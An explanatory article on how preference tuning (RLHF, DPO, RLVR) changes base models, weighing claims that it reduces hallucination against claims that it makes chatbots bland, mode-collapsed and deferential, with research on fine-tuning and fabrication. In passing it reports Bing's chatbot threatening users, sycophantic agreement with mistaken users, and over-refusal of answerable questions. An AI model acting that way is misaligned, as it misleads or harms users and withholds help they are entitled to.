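# Does RLHF reduce hallucination or make chatbots docile? Competing accounts of what preference tuning does to base models

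## How a base model becomes a chatbot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. OpenAI used it in 2022 to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and Google and Anthropic have used versions of it to train Gemini and Claude. Researchers disagree about what it does. Some say it makes chatbots invent fewer facts, while others say it makes them bland and deferential, and that the underlying model was capable of more. Much of the disagreement is about what the base model is like before this training and what each stage of training adds to it.

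### What a base model does with a question

Developers start with a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-4* described that text as a mixture that includes right and wrong solutions to math problems and statements that contradict each other. A base model continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, an answer is one plausible continuation, but so is a second question or the rest of an essay that opens with the first.

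*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, gives several examples of GPT-3 failing to follow instructions. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments, none of them about a frog. When asked what a list was for in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options, as if the question had come from an exam, though it did answer on about half of its attempts. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might produce theories of gravity and the Big Bang.

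A newer and much larger base model behaves similarly. The online textbook RLHF Book prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base and Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both correctly name George W. Bush. The base model then runs on into an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and a stray line about plant breeders' rights, while the tuned model adds the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

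Researchers can get a base model to answer questions by putting worked examples in the prompt. After three questions with their answers, the most likely continuation of a fourth question is a fourth answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) uses three such examples because base models tend to be unstable when asked directly. It also uses two versions of the examples, with and without lists and other formatting, because a base model copies the formatting too. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included well-chosen examples. Some of the difference between a base model and a chatbot therefore comes from prompting, and a study that prompts its base model carelessly will exaggerate the effect of tuning. Other studies leave the base model out.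 The outside experts who tested GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour found its base version hard to use, so OpenAI's safety analysis in *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares two tuned versions.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

Everything developers do to the model after this point is called post-training. The InstructGPT recipe had three steps, and later pipelines mostly extend or rearrange it.

Turning a base model into a chatbot begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also known as imitation learning or behaviour cloning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, some submitted by its customers and some written by the contractors themselves. The resulting dataset had about 13,000 training prompts. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text is now the contractor's answer, so it learns to reply in the manner of the demonstrations. Ouyang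 and colleagues made sixteen passes over the data. The model was overfitting after one pass, as measured by its predictions of unseen demonstrations, but people's ratings of its answers kept improving with more passes.

Demonstrations are slow to write, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to compose a good one. So the contractors next ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. OpenAI used these pairs to fit a reward model, which reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Write y⁺ for the answer in a pair that the contractor preferred and y⁻ for the other. Training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity small, on average over all pairs:

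loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between the answers' scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. The loss shrinks as the reward model scores the preferred answer further above the other. Because the loss depends only on this difference, the absolute level of a score has no meaning.

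The reward is a rough estimate of raters' preferences. Contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some contractors' choices and tested them on others', the models predicted 69.6% of the new contractors' choices, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they were trained on. The reward model has little chance of learning to penalise anything raters tend to overlook, such as a false date in a fluent paragraph.

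### Reinforcement learning with a leash

In the last step the model writes answers to about 31,000 further prompts, this time with no human labels at all. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) nudges the language model towards answers that score well. The full objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

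The symbol π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that a fixed reference model gives it. For InstructGPT, the reference that the model is kept close to is the SFT model rather than the original base model. E stands for an average. The first average is over prompts and the answers that the model in training generates.

Inside it, r(x, y) is the reward. The term after it is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty grows when the model favours answers that the reference would rarely give. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for including it. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it has seen, so a model that drifts too far from the reference can get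 high scores for bad text. Without the penalty, the model could also end up giving only a single high-scoring answer.

The last term, which is optional, rewards the model for still being good at predicting some of the original pretraining text (z), and γ sets the term's weight. OpenAI added it because tuning had worsened the model's performance on some standard benchmarks. Unless OpenAI says otherwise, "InstructGPT" refers to models trained with this term.

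From here on, β is the coefficient on the KL penalty, so raising it keeps the model closer to the reference model and limits how far it can move to increase reward. Some authors use β for the inverse of this coefficient, so in their papers raising β has the opposite effect.

Leave out the pretraining mix, and the objective has an exact solution. Rafailov and colleagues take it from earlier work:

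best π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Z(x) then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Real training only approaches this optimum.

Suppose that for some hard question the SFT model offers a confident guess 90% of the time and says "I don't know" 10% of the time, and that the reward model scores "I don't know" one point higher than the guess. With β at 1, the best policy says "I don't know" about 23% of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so more than 99.9% of the time. If the guess scores one point higher instead, the best policy with β at 0.1 almost never says "I don't know". The objective has no term for truth, so truth can affect the policy only through what raters rewarded and what the reference model already tended to say.

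The formula also implies that an answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however high its reward, and that two answers with equal rewards keep their relative odds. At the optimum, any narrowing among equally good answers must therefore come from differences in their reward scores or from the reference model itself.

The view that tuning reweights existing behaviour fits OpenAI's account of its own work. SFT and reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model together used less than 2% of the compute that went into pretraining GPT-3, and *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggested that the process mostly "unlocks" abilities the model already has. Post-training's share of compute has been rising since. *RLHF Book* puts it at about 5% of the total for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

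### DPO and RLVR

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches for the same optimum without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula above can run backwards. If the best model is the reference reweighted by reward, then the reward of an answer can be recovered from how far its probability has moved: it equals β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put that expression into the pairwise loss, and the prompt term cancels, because both answers share the prompt. What remains is

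loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

Developers can minimise this directly on a stored set of comparisons. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the effect is largest for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Unlike in RLHF, the model doesn't have to generate new answers during training. RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference tuning because both train the model on judgements of which answer is better.

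*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. As *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) explains, this removes both the preference pairs and the model fitted to them, so a correct answer earns its reward whether or not a reader would have liked it. According to the same survey, most such systems keep a KL penalty, but some have dropped it. RLVR can also be used without the earlier training stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model family, reports applying it directly to a base model as well as at the end of a longer pipeline.

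### Which stage did it?

The stages run one after another on the same network, and people routinely credit an effect to the wrong one, partly because the stages are named loosely. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes training as two stages, next-word prediction and then RLHF, and doesn't mention SFT separately. The company's InstructGPT announcement also counts the contractors' demonstrations as part of RLHF. A comparison of such a model "before and after RLHF" may therefore show the effect of everything that happened after pretraining.

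The models that outsiders could test added to the confusion. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the InstructGPT models it sold access to used a "slightly different training method" from the published one. A well-known essay on the forum LessWrong then blamed RLHF for the narrow, repetitive answers of a later model, text-davinci-002. The answers were repetitive, but they were not evidence about RLHF, because OpenAI had produced the model by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had given top marks. OpenAI used RLHF for its successor, text-davinci-003. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* withdrew the essay's claim about RLHF, acknowledging that it is easy "to promote an attractive hypothesis to the status of decisive fact".

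Open models with a saved checkpoint after each training stage have made better tests possible, though the order of the stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists OLMo 2, which went through SFT, DPO and then RLVR, and Apertus 1.5, which had reinforcement learning before DPO and a further alignment stage at the end. The effects attributed to a method such as DPO are also often partly due to the training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of Olmo 3 through the same sequence of methods with different training data, and found that the same stage reduced the variety of their outputs by different amounts.

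### Two kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's GPT-4 report distinguishes two kinds, closed-domain and open-domain.

A closed-domain hallucination contradicts or adds to a text that the model was supposed to stick to. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary that says a company's quarterly revenue exceeded analysts' expectations, when the original news article says it fell short. An open-domain hallucination is a false claim about the world, with no supplied text to check it against. In the paper's example, a model asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature names Haruki Murakami instead of Jon Fosse.

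A model can avoid the summary error by reading carefully, even if it knows nothing about the company, but to avoid the Nobel error it must have learned the answer or decline to give one. A single sentence can also meet one standard and fail the other, because a true fact that a summary brings in from outside the article still counts as a closed-domain hallucination. Progress on one kind is therefore weak evidence of progress on the other. The best-known figures in this debate, the fall from 41% for GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT that Ouyang and colleagues reported, measure only closed-domain hallucination.

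## The two accounts and the separate claims inside them

The best-known claim that human feedback would cure hallucination came from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. In March 2023 he spoke to Craig Smith for an IEEE Spectrum article, *Hallucinations could blunt ChatGPT's success*. Smith reported that Sutskever was confident the problem would disappear in time, as language models learned to anchor their answers in reality. He expected RLHF to teach them this.

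Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, disagreed. According to the newsletter Turing Post's summary of the article, he thought that repeated rounds of human feedback would not be enough and that developers would have to change the underlying architecture. In a post about the article, reproduced on the recommendation site upcarta, LeCun framed the dispute as whether AI systems need grounding in reality or can learn from language alone, and answered that they need grounding. His objection applies to language models both before and after tuning, so a person can reject Sutskever's forecast on these grounds without believing that RLHF damages the models.

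A month later, John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and the lead author of the paper that introduced PPO, made a more limited case in his talk *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). He argued that imitation learning is not enough to prevent hallucination and that RLHF can make a model more truthful. This claim compares two training methods, so it could be right even if hallucination never goes away. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised less than Sutskever. O'Brien (2023) reported in *Tech experts are starting to doubt...* that Altman expected the problem to be much better within a year and a half to two years.

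Call Schulman's view the truthfulness account: preference tuning makes models more truthful, and it does so by going beyond imitation.

### Lobotomies and masks

The word "lobotomized" reached the headlines in February 2023 because Microsoft restricted its new Bing chatbot, which had threatened users and declared its love for them, especially in long conversations. The company limited users to 50 messages a day and five per conversation. Ars Technica covered the change in *Microsoft "lobotomized" AI-powered Bing Chat, and its fans aren't happy* (2023), and Gizmodo used the same word in *Mourn the Death of Sydney, Microsoft's Lobotomized AI* (Sydney was the chatbot's code name). Capping messages doesn't retrain a model, so at least part of what the headlines called a lobotomy had nothing to do with RLHF.

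Writers on LessWrong made a similar complaint about training itself. A comment under *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022), the essay that mistakenly blamed RLHF for text-davinci-002's repetitive answers, compares the tuned model to "a clerk which is good at slavishly following instructions" but brainwashed into dullness and fixated on a single answer. The commenter reasoned that a base model must infer from the prompt what sort of person might be writing, because its training text comes from all sorts of people. Raters' scores reward only one sort of writer, a composite of whatever the contractors liked. After enough tuning, the commenter argued, the model no longer needs to infer the writer and writes as that composite whatever the prompt.

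The commenter also thought that RLHF made models easier to use but not more capable. In their view, a base model could do anything the tuned model does if it had suitable examples or further training.

A drawing brought the idea to a wider public. Lambert's *What's With the Shoggoths?* traces it to December 2022, when a Twitter user called TetraspaceWest drew base GPT-3 as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and beside it GPT-3 after RLHF as the same monster holding up a tiny smiley-face mask. In February 2023 another user, anthrupad, drew the most widely shared version, which labels the monster as pretraining, a small human face as SFT and the smiley as RLHF. Scott Alexander had meanwhile made the same point on the blog Astral Codex Ten, writing that ChatGPT was no more advanced than its predecessors and merely hid their alien nature better.

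These pictures contradict each other, because a lobotomy destroys tissue while a mask leaves whatever is behind it untouched. The essayist Gwern, a sharp critic of tuned models' prose, favors the mask picture. *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?* (Gwern, 2023) argues that chatbots write bad fiction because RLHF trained them to be boring, and that the model underneath is much better. There may also be no true self behind the mask. Lambert leaves open whether post-training conceals a stable agent, selects one of many latent characters, or builds a default character in a system that has no single self.

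### What "lobotomised" can mean

People who call a tuned model lobotomised may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

The most serious claim is that the model has lost knowledge or skill, so that no prompt will get it to do something it once could, such as name a river or repair a program. A single failure is weak evidence of this, because a different prompt might have worked. Gwern's rule is that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. One good answer is enough to refute a claim of loss, while supporting the claim takes failures across many prompts, preferably even after some retraining. If retraining on a few hundred examples brings a skill back, tuning probably suppressed it without erasing it.

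A different complaint is that the model loses variety, concentrating on a few answers where many would be acceptable. Researchers call this mode collapse. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page Gwern began in 2022, says that casual users tend to miss the loss because it shows only across many outputs.

A model has lost steerability if it fails to adopt a style, view or role that the prompt asks for. Gwern's usual example is a chatbot that keeps rhyming when the user asks for a poem that doesn't rhyme. Steerability is different from variety, which is how much a model's outputs vary when the user leaves the choice open. A model that writes rhyming quatrains by default but free verse on request has lost variety but is still steerable.

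The remaining charge is that tuning has added deference, meaning that the model fits its answers to what the user seems to want to hear. This counts as sycophancy when it makes the answers less accurate. Deference seems to conflict with lost steerability, since a deferential model should write free verse when told to. But both can be true of one model if it ignores some explicit requests and gives way to wishes that the user never stated as a request. For example, a model is steerable if it argues well against a user's own view when asked to, and deferential if it endorses that view against the evidence when the user only mentions it in passing.

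### What "reduces hallucination" can mean

The truthfulness account also contains several claims. Give a model a set of questions, and let c be the share it answers correctly, w the share it answers wrongly and a the share on which it abstains, so that

c + w + a = 1

The simplest claim is that tuning leads to fewer false statements, so w falls. It can fall because the model gets more answers right or because it attempts fewer questions. Researchers sometimes instead report the error rate among attempted answers, w / (c + w), which can move in the opposite direction. Suppose a model answers every question and gets half of them right before tuning, but afterward gets 30% right, gets 40% wrong, and abstains on 30%. Then w falls from 50% to 40%, while the error rate among attempted answers rises from 50% to 57%.

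The tuned model in that example abstains mostly on questions it used to get right, which make up 20 of every 30 it now declines. The claim that tuning makes a model abstain more when it is unsure is therefore stronger than the claim that it abstains more often. It also requires the new abstentions to fall mainly on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong.

Better calibration is a further claim, about confidence. A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a share p turn out to be correct:

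P(correct | confidence = p) = p

Calibration can improve while the number of false answers stays the same. A model that is wrong half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated on those questions, but it isn't very useful. The drop in hallucination reported for InstructGPT measures only the rate of false statements, not selective abstention or calibration.

### Testing the definitions on hard cases

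A model that refuses every question makes no false statements, so a researcher who counted only those would conclude that it doesn't hallucinate. But it hasn't learned to abstain when unsure, because it also refuses questions it could answer, and it expresses no confidence that anyone could check for calibration. A user would call it lobotomised. Its outputs have no variety and no prompt can steer it, yet it may still hold every fact it learned in pretraining.

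A model that always tells the same good joke has lost variety, but the joke contains nothing false, and a user who asks once still gets a good one. The loss shows only when the responses to many users are compared. If the model can still tell a different joke, or one about accountants, when asked, its skill and steerability are intact.

The objective behind RLHF can produce this result without any malfunction, because it scores each answer separately and doesn't reward variety across them. Suppose the reference model tells ten jokes equally often, and the reward model scores one of them half a point above the rest. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies that joke's relative odds by e⁵, or about 148, so its share rises from 10% to 94% even if raters don't dislike the other nine.

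Some loss of variety is an improvement. One reply to Janus's essay gives the example of a user asking whether a claim is true when the model assigns it an 80% probability. A model that samples its answer in proportion will say "yes" about 80% of the time and "no" otherwise. A good assistant will say "probably" every time, so its answers don't vary, but each user gets a fair idea of the odds. The definition of mode collapse therefore needs the condition that many answers would be acceptable.

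The hardest case is a model that says "I don't know" where the base model would be right 30% of the time. On 100 such questions, tuning has removed 70 false answers and 30 correct ones. If a benchmark counts only correct answers, the score falls from 30% to zero, which looks like lost knowledge. If it counts only false answers, tuning looks like a complete success. Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much harm errors do. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k, guessing has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7k, which beats abstaining only when k is below about 0.43. The penalty is usually that low in a pub quiz, but not for a question about drug doses.

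The 30% score can also mean two things. The base model may have a 30% chance on each question, in which case abstaining throughout can be a reasonable response to uncertainty. Or it may reliably know 30 of the answers and miss the other 70, in which case a well-tuned model would answer the 30. The average score is the same either way, so researchers have to sample each question repeatedly to tell the two situations apart. They can also ask the tuned model for its best guess. If it is then right 30% of the time, it has kept the knowledge and only its default behaviour has changed. Even so, answering "I don't know" gives the user less information than a guess marked as 30% likely.

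### Where the accounts agree and conflict

Tuning could make a model more truthful, less varied and more flattering at the same time. A single cause could explain both the gain in truthfulness and the loss of variety. Another commenter under Janus's essay suspected that fine-tuning largely teaches a model to give its most likely answer, since that answer is the most likely to be correct or reasonable. Suppose a base model gives the right date for a battle in 60% of samples and various wrong dates in the rest. Always giving the most likely date would remove both the errors and the variety. If the most likely date were wrong, the same change would make the model wrong every time.

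People on both sides have accepted parts of the opposing case. Three months after the talk on hallucination, Schulman (2023) described RLHF in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get. Gwern thinks mode collapse persists because the training that causes it often greatly improves a model's default answers.

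The accounts do conflict over deference. Agreeing with a mistaken user means stating a falsehood, so rewarding that agreement works against truthfulness. Average error rates can hide this conflict, because a model may make fewer errors on neutral questions but more when the user has already expressed an opinion. Losing knowledge during tuning would also be a problem for the truthfulness account, since a model that has lost a fact can only abstain or make something up.

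The two accounts also differ over causes, and four kinds of comparison can help separate them. One follows a single model from base to SFT to RLHF. If the truthfulness account is right, SFT should leave fabrication as common as before or make it worse, and the improvement should come with RLHF. Proponents of the lobotomy account originally blamed RLHF as well, but their evidence came from a model trained with SFT and no RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a forum post written in reply, reported more collapse in that model than in RLHF models, and in some cases more varied outputs from RLHF models than from base models. If SFT causes most of the narrowing, critics can still call the result a lobotomy, but preference tuning is not its main cause.

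Comparing a chat model with a well-prompted base model tests whether the extra training was necessary. On Schulman's view, worked examples in the prompt shouldn't close the gap in truthfulness, because the base model would still be imitating. If the clerk comment is right, the base model should catch up.

To test whether any harm comes from preference tuning itself or from what raters happened to like, researchers could start from one checkpoint and vary only the reward. The existing evidence is less controlled. Gwern found the prose of Claude 2 and Claude 3 less objectionable than ChatGPT's, and Anthropic had trained those models partly on preferences from an AI system applying written principles. This suggests that the source of the preferences may matter, but the two companies' models differed in too many other ways to be sure.

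Researchers can also use a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity to detect, for example, whether the model represents a statement as true. The truthfulness account depends on there being some internal difference between questions the model can answer and questions it can't, because tuning can teach the model to decline only the second kind if that difference exists. Probes can also distinguish whether tuning removed what the model knew (the lobotomy) or only hid it (the mask), which is often impossible from behaviour alone.

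| Comparison | Truthfulness account | Lobotomy account | Result that fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, SFT and RLHF versions of one model | False statements hold steady or rise with SFT, then fall with RLHF; abstention becomes more selective | Variety and steerability fall, most steeply with RLHF; deference rises | RLHF reduces false statements and variety together |
| Well-prompted base model and chat model | The chat model makes fewer false statements even when the base model has good examples | The base model matches the chat model on knowledge and skill, with more variety and a wider range of roles | Equal knowledge, with more abstention and less variety in the chat model |
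| Change of reward, same starting model | A higher penalty for wrong answers than for "I don't know" reduces false statements | Strong version: any single scale of "better" narrows the model. Weak version: blandness and deference follow raters' tastes | Behaviour shifts towards whatever earns reward |
| Probes of the model's internals | A signal separates known from unknown answers, and RLHF ties the model's replies to it more closely | Lobotomy: probes find facts in the base model that they cannot find after tuning. Mask: the facts remain, but the replies fail to use them | The facts remain, and the tuned model uses them on some questions but not on others |

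## Why imitating answers can teach a model to make things up

The truthfulness account predicts that SFT leaves fabrication as common as before or makes it worse, even though most demonstrations are correct answers written by careful people. Schulman explained why in an April 2023 talk, using a question about a Star Wars film.

### The Han Solo example

In his talk, according to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman compared a language model to a knowledge graph, a web of facts absorbed during pretraining. Fine-tuning then teaches the model a function that reads from the graph and writes an answer. Suppose the demonstrations include the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" and the answer "Sci-Fi". The model already has this fact, so the example only teaches it to report what the graph contains.

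Suppose the training examples also include a question asking for the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the contractor correctly writes "Solo". If the pretraining text never mentioned the film, the graph doesn't contain this fact, but training raises the probability of "Solo" anyway. The loss on this example is −log π("Solo" | question), so training rewards the model for confidently giving a title it has no basis for, and not for saying "I don't know". If a user later asks about another film missing from the graph, the model may again give a confident title, which will probably be wrong. Schulman added that incorrect demonstrations can do the reverse and train a model to withhold facts it has.

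A more general version of the argument dates from 2021. Let h stand for whatever the demonstrator knows and the model doesn't. A perfect imitator's answers follow

P(answer | question) = Σₕ P(answer | question, h) · P(h | question)

Drawing an answer from this distribution amounts to guessing h and then answering as someone who knew h would. Say the model gives "Solo" a 40% chance of being the title and spreads the other 60% over wrong titles. People who know the title state it without expressing doubt, so a model that imitates them perfectly will answer "Solo" 40% of the time and a wrong title the other 60%, also without expressing doubt. The model's probabilities are accurate, but a user who sees a single answer can't tell that it was a guess. More demonstrations of the same kind won't help, since the model is already imitating perfectly.

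### Goldberg's case for reinforcement learning

The computational linguist Yoav Goldberg had wondered why anyone would use reinforcement learning on language models when learning from demonstrations is so much easier. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, expanded Schulman's example into an answer. The argument applies only to questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge, which means that it concerns open-domain hallucination. It leaves out creative writing and tasks with a supplied text, such as those on which, as a commenter under the essay pointed out, InstructGPT's SFT models had hallucinated less than its RLHF models. In outline:

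1. The people who write demonstrations know things that the model doesn't.
2. Training on their answers rewards the model for answering without knowledge.
3. The model carries this habit over to other questions.
4. Developers can't remove the harmful examples, because they don't know what the model knows.
5. Scoring the model's own answers avoids the problem, because invented answers are usually wrong and get low scores.

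Goldberg argued that a model trained on an answer it doesn't know may either memorise that question and answer, which is harmless but of little use, or generalise, as developers want it to, and so learn to make things up. He writes that this argument "provably holds", but experiments are needed to establish whether a network memorises or generalises, and whether developers can find out what it knows.

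Goldberg also gave two arguments that he found less compelling. The first is that demonstrations show only right answers, while a learner who can try an answer and be told it is wrong is much harder to mislead. The second is that imitation penalises the model for every departure from the demonstrator's wording, even when its own wording is just as good. A scorer could accept every good phrasing, so reinforcement learning should allow more varied answers than imitation does, which is the opposite of what the lobotomy account implies. Goldberg was never convinced that this second argument mattered much, since supervised learning works well in practice.

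### What happens when a model learns new facts

To test the argument, researchers first have to establish what a model knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, giving 170 answers per question. They called a fact Unknown if none of the 170 was right and HighlyKnown if the most likely answer was right all ten times, with two categories in between. For example, the location of Benedict was Unknown because the model suggested Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County. About 36% of the questions were Unknown.

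They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model answered every test question, so whenever its accuracy fell, it was giving more false answers.

The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the others. Accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes over the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. At that point, dropping the Unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. Further training made the model less accurate. A model trained only on Unknown facts scored 37.5% when Gekhman and colleagues stopped training early and 25.8% after 50 passes. Even on HighlyKnown questions, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

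A simple equation fits the results across all the mixtures:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K and U are the Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole dataset. Learning an Unknown example lowers accuracy about as much as learning a Known one raises it. The pattern also held, more weakly, for kinds of fact absent from the training data, with coefficients of 3.2 for K and −3.0 for U. Training on the locations of obscure places could thus make the model worse at answering questions about who founded something. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers not based on its existing knowledge.

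Another possible explanation is that new facts corrupted old ones without the model learning to guess. From Schulman's example, we would expect the model to invent answers to questions it could never answer, but much of the damage here was to answers it used to get right.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish between the two explanations in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first reproduced the harm in open models. As Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 percentage points from a peak of 93%. Training on known facts alone did not cause this drop.

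Then they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names blended from real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. When the model learned a million such facts, its accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with the blended names and by no more than four with the codes. With 10,000 facts, the losses were 10.3 and 2.1 points, and names that were part blend and part code fell in between. A general habit of guessing should have lowered accuracy equally for both kinds of name, since both were equally unknown to the model.

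Kaplan and colleagues explain this as interference. In their mathematical model, learning a new fact shifts the scores of answers to an old question in proportion to how much the network's representations of the two subjects overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" as the location of Milan, because the network represents both as cities. A random code causes little interference because its representation overlaps with very little. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding from earlier work, that learning new facts makes their answers more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

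So interference probably accounts for most of the loss of known facts. The experiment is weaker evidence about Schulman's example, because it tested only facts the model had known before. A habit of guessing learned on random codes might also be limited to random codes.

Most of this interference can also be avoided. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, much like the KL penalty in RLHF. This cut the 15-point loss to about two points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. If RLHF protects a model's knowledge, some of the protection that people attribute to human feedback may come from the KL penalty.

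These results also bear on an objection from commenters on Goldberg's essay, who thought its argument assumed that fine-tuning changes only the last few layers and leaves the model's stored knowledge alone. If developers train all the weights, they argued, learning "Solo" adds the fact as pretraining would have, so the model is no longer guessing when it gives that answer. They were right that full fine-tuning can add facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained all the weights, the model learned about 95% of the new facts, but its accuracy on the old ones ended at 78%, compared with 96% after training on known facts alone. When they trained only the attention layers, the model learned 1% of the new facts and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones.

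It is hard to say how much of this happens in commercial training. Gekhman and colleagues found that accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes over the training data, and OpenAI made sixteen passes over InstructGPT's demonstrations. But OpenAI's data were far more varied than the lists of isolated facts that Gekhman and colleagues used.

### What a model does with questions it can't answer

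The most direct test of the guessing habit comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They reasoned that a model can't match each unfamiliar question in its training data to the right answer, but can still lower its loss by learning which answers are common among such questions. The best blind guess for SFT is

P_unf = argmin_P Σᵢ −log P(aᵢ)

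where the sum runs over the answers aᵢ to the unfamiliar training questions. The solution is simply the mix of answers in that part of the data. If 30% of them are "I don't know", the best blind guess says "I don't know" 30% of the time. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would fall back on this mix whenever a new question was unfamiliar too.

They tested this by fine-tuning two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In the first copy's training data, the correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters. In the second's, that was true only of the familiar questions, while the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards giving all four letters equal probability and the second towards an even split between B and C, whatever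 the right answer was.

A second experiment used TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. Kang and colleagues measured a question's unfamiliarity by how many of the base model's 12 sampled answers were wrong, and trained models on three versions of the data. The first version gave the true answer to every question, and the model trained on it gave more false answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and its model increasingly said "I don't know" instead of giving false answers as the test questions became less familiar. The third had the same number of "I don't know" answers but placed them at random, and its model said "I don't know" about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

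This is good evidence for the part of the argument that the interference experiments leave open. How a model responds when it lacks an answer depends on the responses it was trained to give to unfamiliar questions, and training it on true answers to such questions teaches it to guess. The evidence is clearest for questions that are either very familiar or very unfamiliar to the model. As Kang and colleagues acknowledge, many real questions are partly familiar, and their account doesn't predict how a model will respond to those.

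The experiment also counts against Goldberg's conclusion. The model that learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions did so by imitation alone.

### Learning from another model's answers

Schulman and Goldberg both applied the argument to a practice that was spreading in the spring of 2023. Developers were training small open models on the answers of OpenAI's models, which was much cheaper than hiring contractors. The best-known result was Alpaca, a chatbot from Stanford. The answers came from a larger model, but they could still draw on knowledge that the small model lacked. According to The Decoder, Schulman predicted that the small model would learn to follow instructions and also to hallucinate more. Goldberg expected it to copy the larger model's refusals as well, so that it might decline questions it could have answered.

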